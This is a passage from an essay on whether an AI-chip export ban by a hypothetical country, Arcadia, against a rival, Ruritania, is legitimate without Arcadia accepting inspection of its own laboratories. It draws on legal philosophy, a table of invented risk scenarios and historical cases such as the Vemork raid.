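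David Luban, an American philosopher, has argued that international courts get little legitimacy from the governments that create them and must earn it by treating defendants fairly. On this view, the acquittals at Nuremberg and the hearing over Katyn gave the court some legitimacy, even though the victors chose the judges. Some of the trial's German critics came close to the same position. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Nuremberg in Retrospect* quotes Hans Ehard, the Minister-President of Bavaria, who argued strongly that the court had not applied existing law but still praised the trial as "a guidepost for the further development of the law of nations".

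These defences work well for murder. If the police catch one of two killers, the conviction still matters to the family of that killer's victim, even though the other killer goes free. Arcadia can also usefully apply Luban's test by letting a buyer challenge a refusal and see the evidence against it. But catching one murderer doesn't make the other more dangerous, whereas holding back one competitor in a race may let the other win.

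### The harm a rule prevents

A government can also defend a rule without appealing to blame, by pointing to the harm it prevents. Lacey and Pickard (2020), in *Criminal Law as a Regulative Public Institution*, argue that even criminal law exists mainly to regulate harmful conduct. On their view, hypocrisy can take away a person's standing to blame a friend, but not a state's standing to apply the law. They do think, however, that severe injustice can raise doubts about the state's legitimacy as a whole.

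If they are right about burglary, the point should apply even more easily to export licences. A chip ban would then be legitimate if it made a catastrophe less likely by enough to outweigh its drawbacks. That depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory racing at full speed has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, inspection cuts this to 5%, and the ban stops Ruritania completely.

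| Where the danger comes from | No ban, both race | Ban, Arcadia races | Ban, Arcadia accepts inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country adds its own 10% risk | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Only the first to finish matters, and both are equally careless | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Only the first to finish matters, and Ruritania's risk is 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The 15% assumes that each country is equally likely to finish first. If every project adds its own danger, stopping one helps even if the other keeps racing. If only the winner's project matters and both countries are equally careless, the ban alone changes who would cause a disaster but doesn't make one less likely. The whole safety benefit then comes from Arcadia inspecting its own laboratories. Without the ban, Arcadia might not accept inspection for fear of losing its lead, which is the best safety argument for combining the ban with inspection.

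In practice, a ban only slows a rival down and inspectors might miss things, so the differences would be smaller. But the example shows that if Arcadia wants to race and still call its ban a safety measure, it has to establish either that the number of projects matters or that Ruritania is more careless than Arcadia.

The last row is an example of unequal duties for unequal dangers, which people often accept. Many cities ban fuel tankers from road tunnels but allow cars. Few people call this unfair to tanker drivers, because the rule depends on what the vehicle carries, not on who owns it. California's AI law uses thresholds in a similar way.

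Applied consistently, though, this principle puts the heaviest duties on the leading country. If more capable models are more dangerous, Arcadia's laboratories need more supervision than Ruritania's. Defenders of the first ban therefore need another reason to think Ruritania more dangerous, and they usually cite its form of government.

### The fear of an authoritarian lead

Standing, equality, coherence and the prevention of harm all favour the Arcadia that accepts inspection. Consent and guilt favour neither version, because consent is missing from both and guilt is irrelevant to both. But a democratic Arcadia can object that these arguments leave out its greatest fear, which is that authoritarian states will control AI. Amodei has written that if careful companies refused to build AI, this might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

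The argument runs roughly as follows. A government without free elections or independent courts could use powerful AI to watch its whole population, crush any opposition, and then coerce its neighbours. If its lead became permanent, nobody could ever correct this. Voters and judges can at least restrain a democracy that misuses AI. The two countries therefore differ in a relevant way, even if their laboratories are equally careful. Arcadia is not a hypocrite either, because it is committed to preventing tyranny, and racing may serve that commitment better than slowing down.

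When a rival is dangerous enough, people accept that a country may deny it a weapon without accepting the same limits itself. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos, trained in Britain, blew up equipment at Vemork that was making heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, while the United States and Britain were building their own bomb. Hardly anyone now thinks the Allies needed to stop their own project or offer Germany inspections to justify the raid.

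The Allies were at war with a government that was committing mass murder, but by late 1944 their intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the American project only because he feared a German one, resigned. The project continued and produced the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan. Fear of a rival may be a good reason to start a race, but the people in it may not stop when that reason disappears.

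The fear of tyranny also answers only some of the objections to the first ban. It can justify keeping chips from Ruritania, and probably does if the danger is as great as the ban's defenders think. It does much less to justify Arcadia's refusal to let anyone inspect its own laboratories, because if a model escaped human control, the danger would be much the same whether or not the people who lost control of it had been elected.

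Inspection does carry risks for a state in this position. Inspectors might leak secrets, and stopping a training run might let an uninspected rival catch up. Arcadia could reduce the first risk by choosing inspectors from countries it trusts, although Ruritania would then have less reason to believe them. It could reduce the second by limiting how much of its lead a delay could use up. Both risks are reasons to design inspections carefully, and a government that raises them only as reasons to have no inspections will struggle to persuade anyone abroad.

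That audience matters because elections protect the people who can vote in them. A doctor in Kinshasa has no vote in the United States or China, and she could suffer from a mistake in either country's laboratories. She may well prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but she would still have good reason to want someone else to check how the Americans used it.
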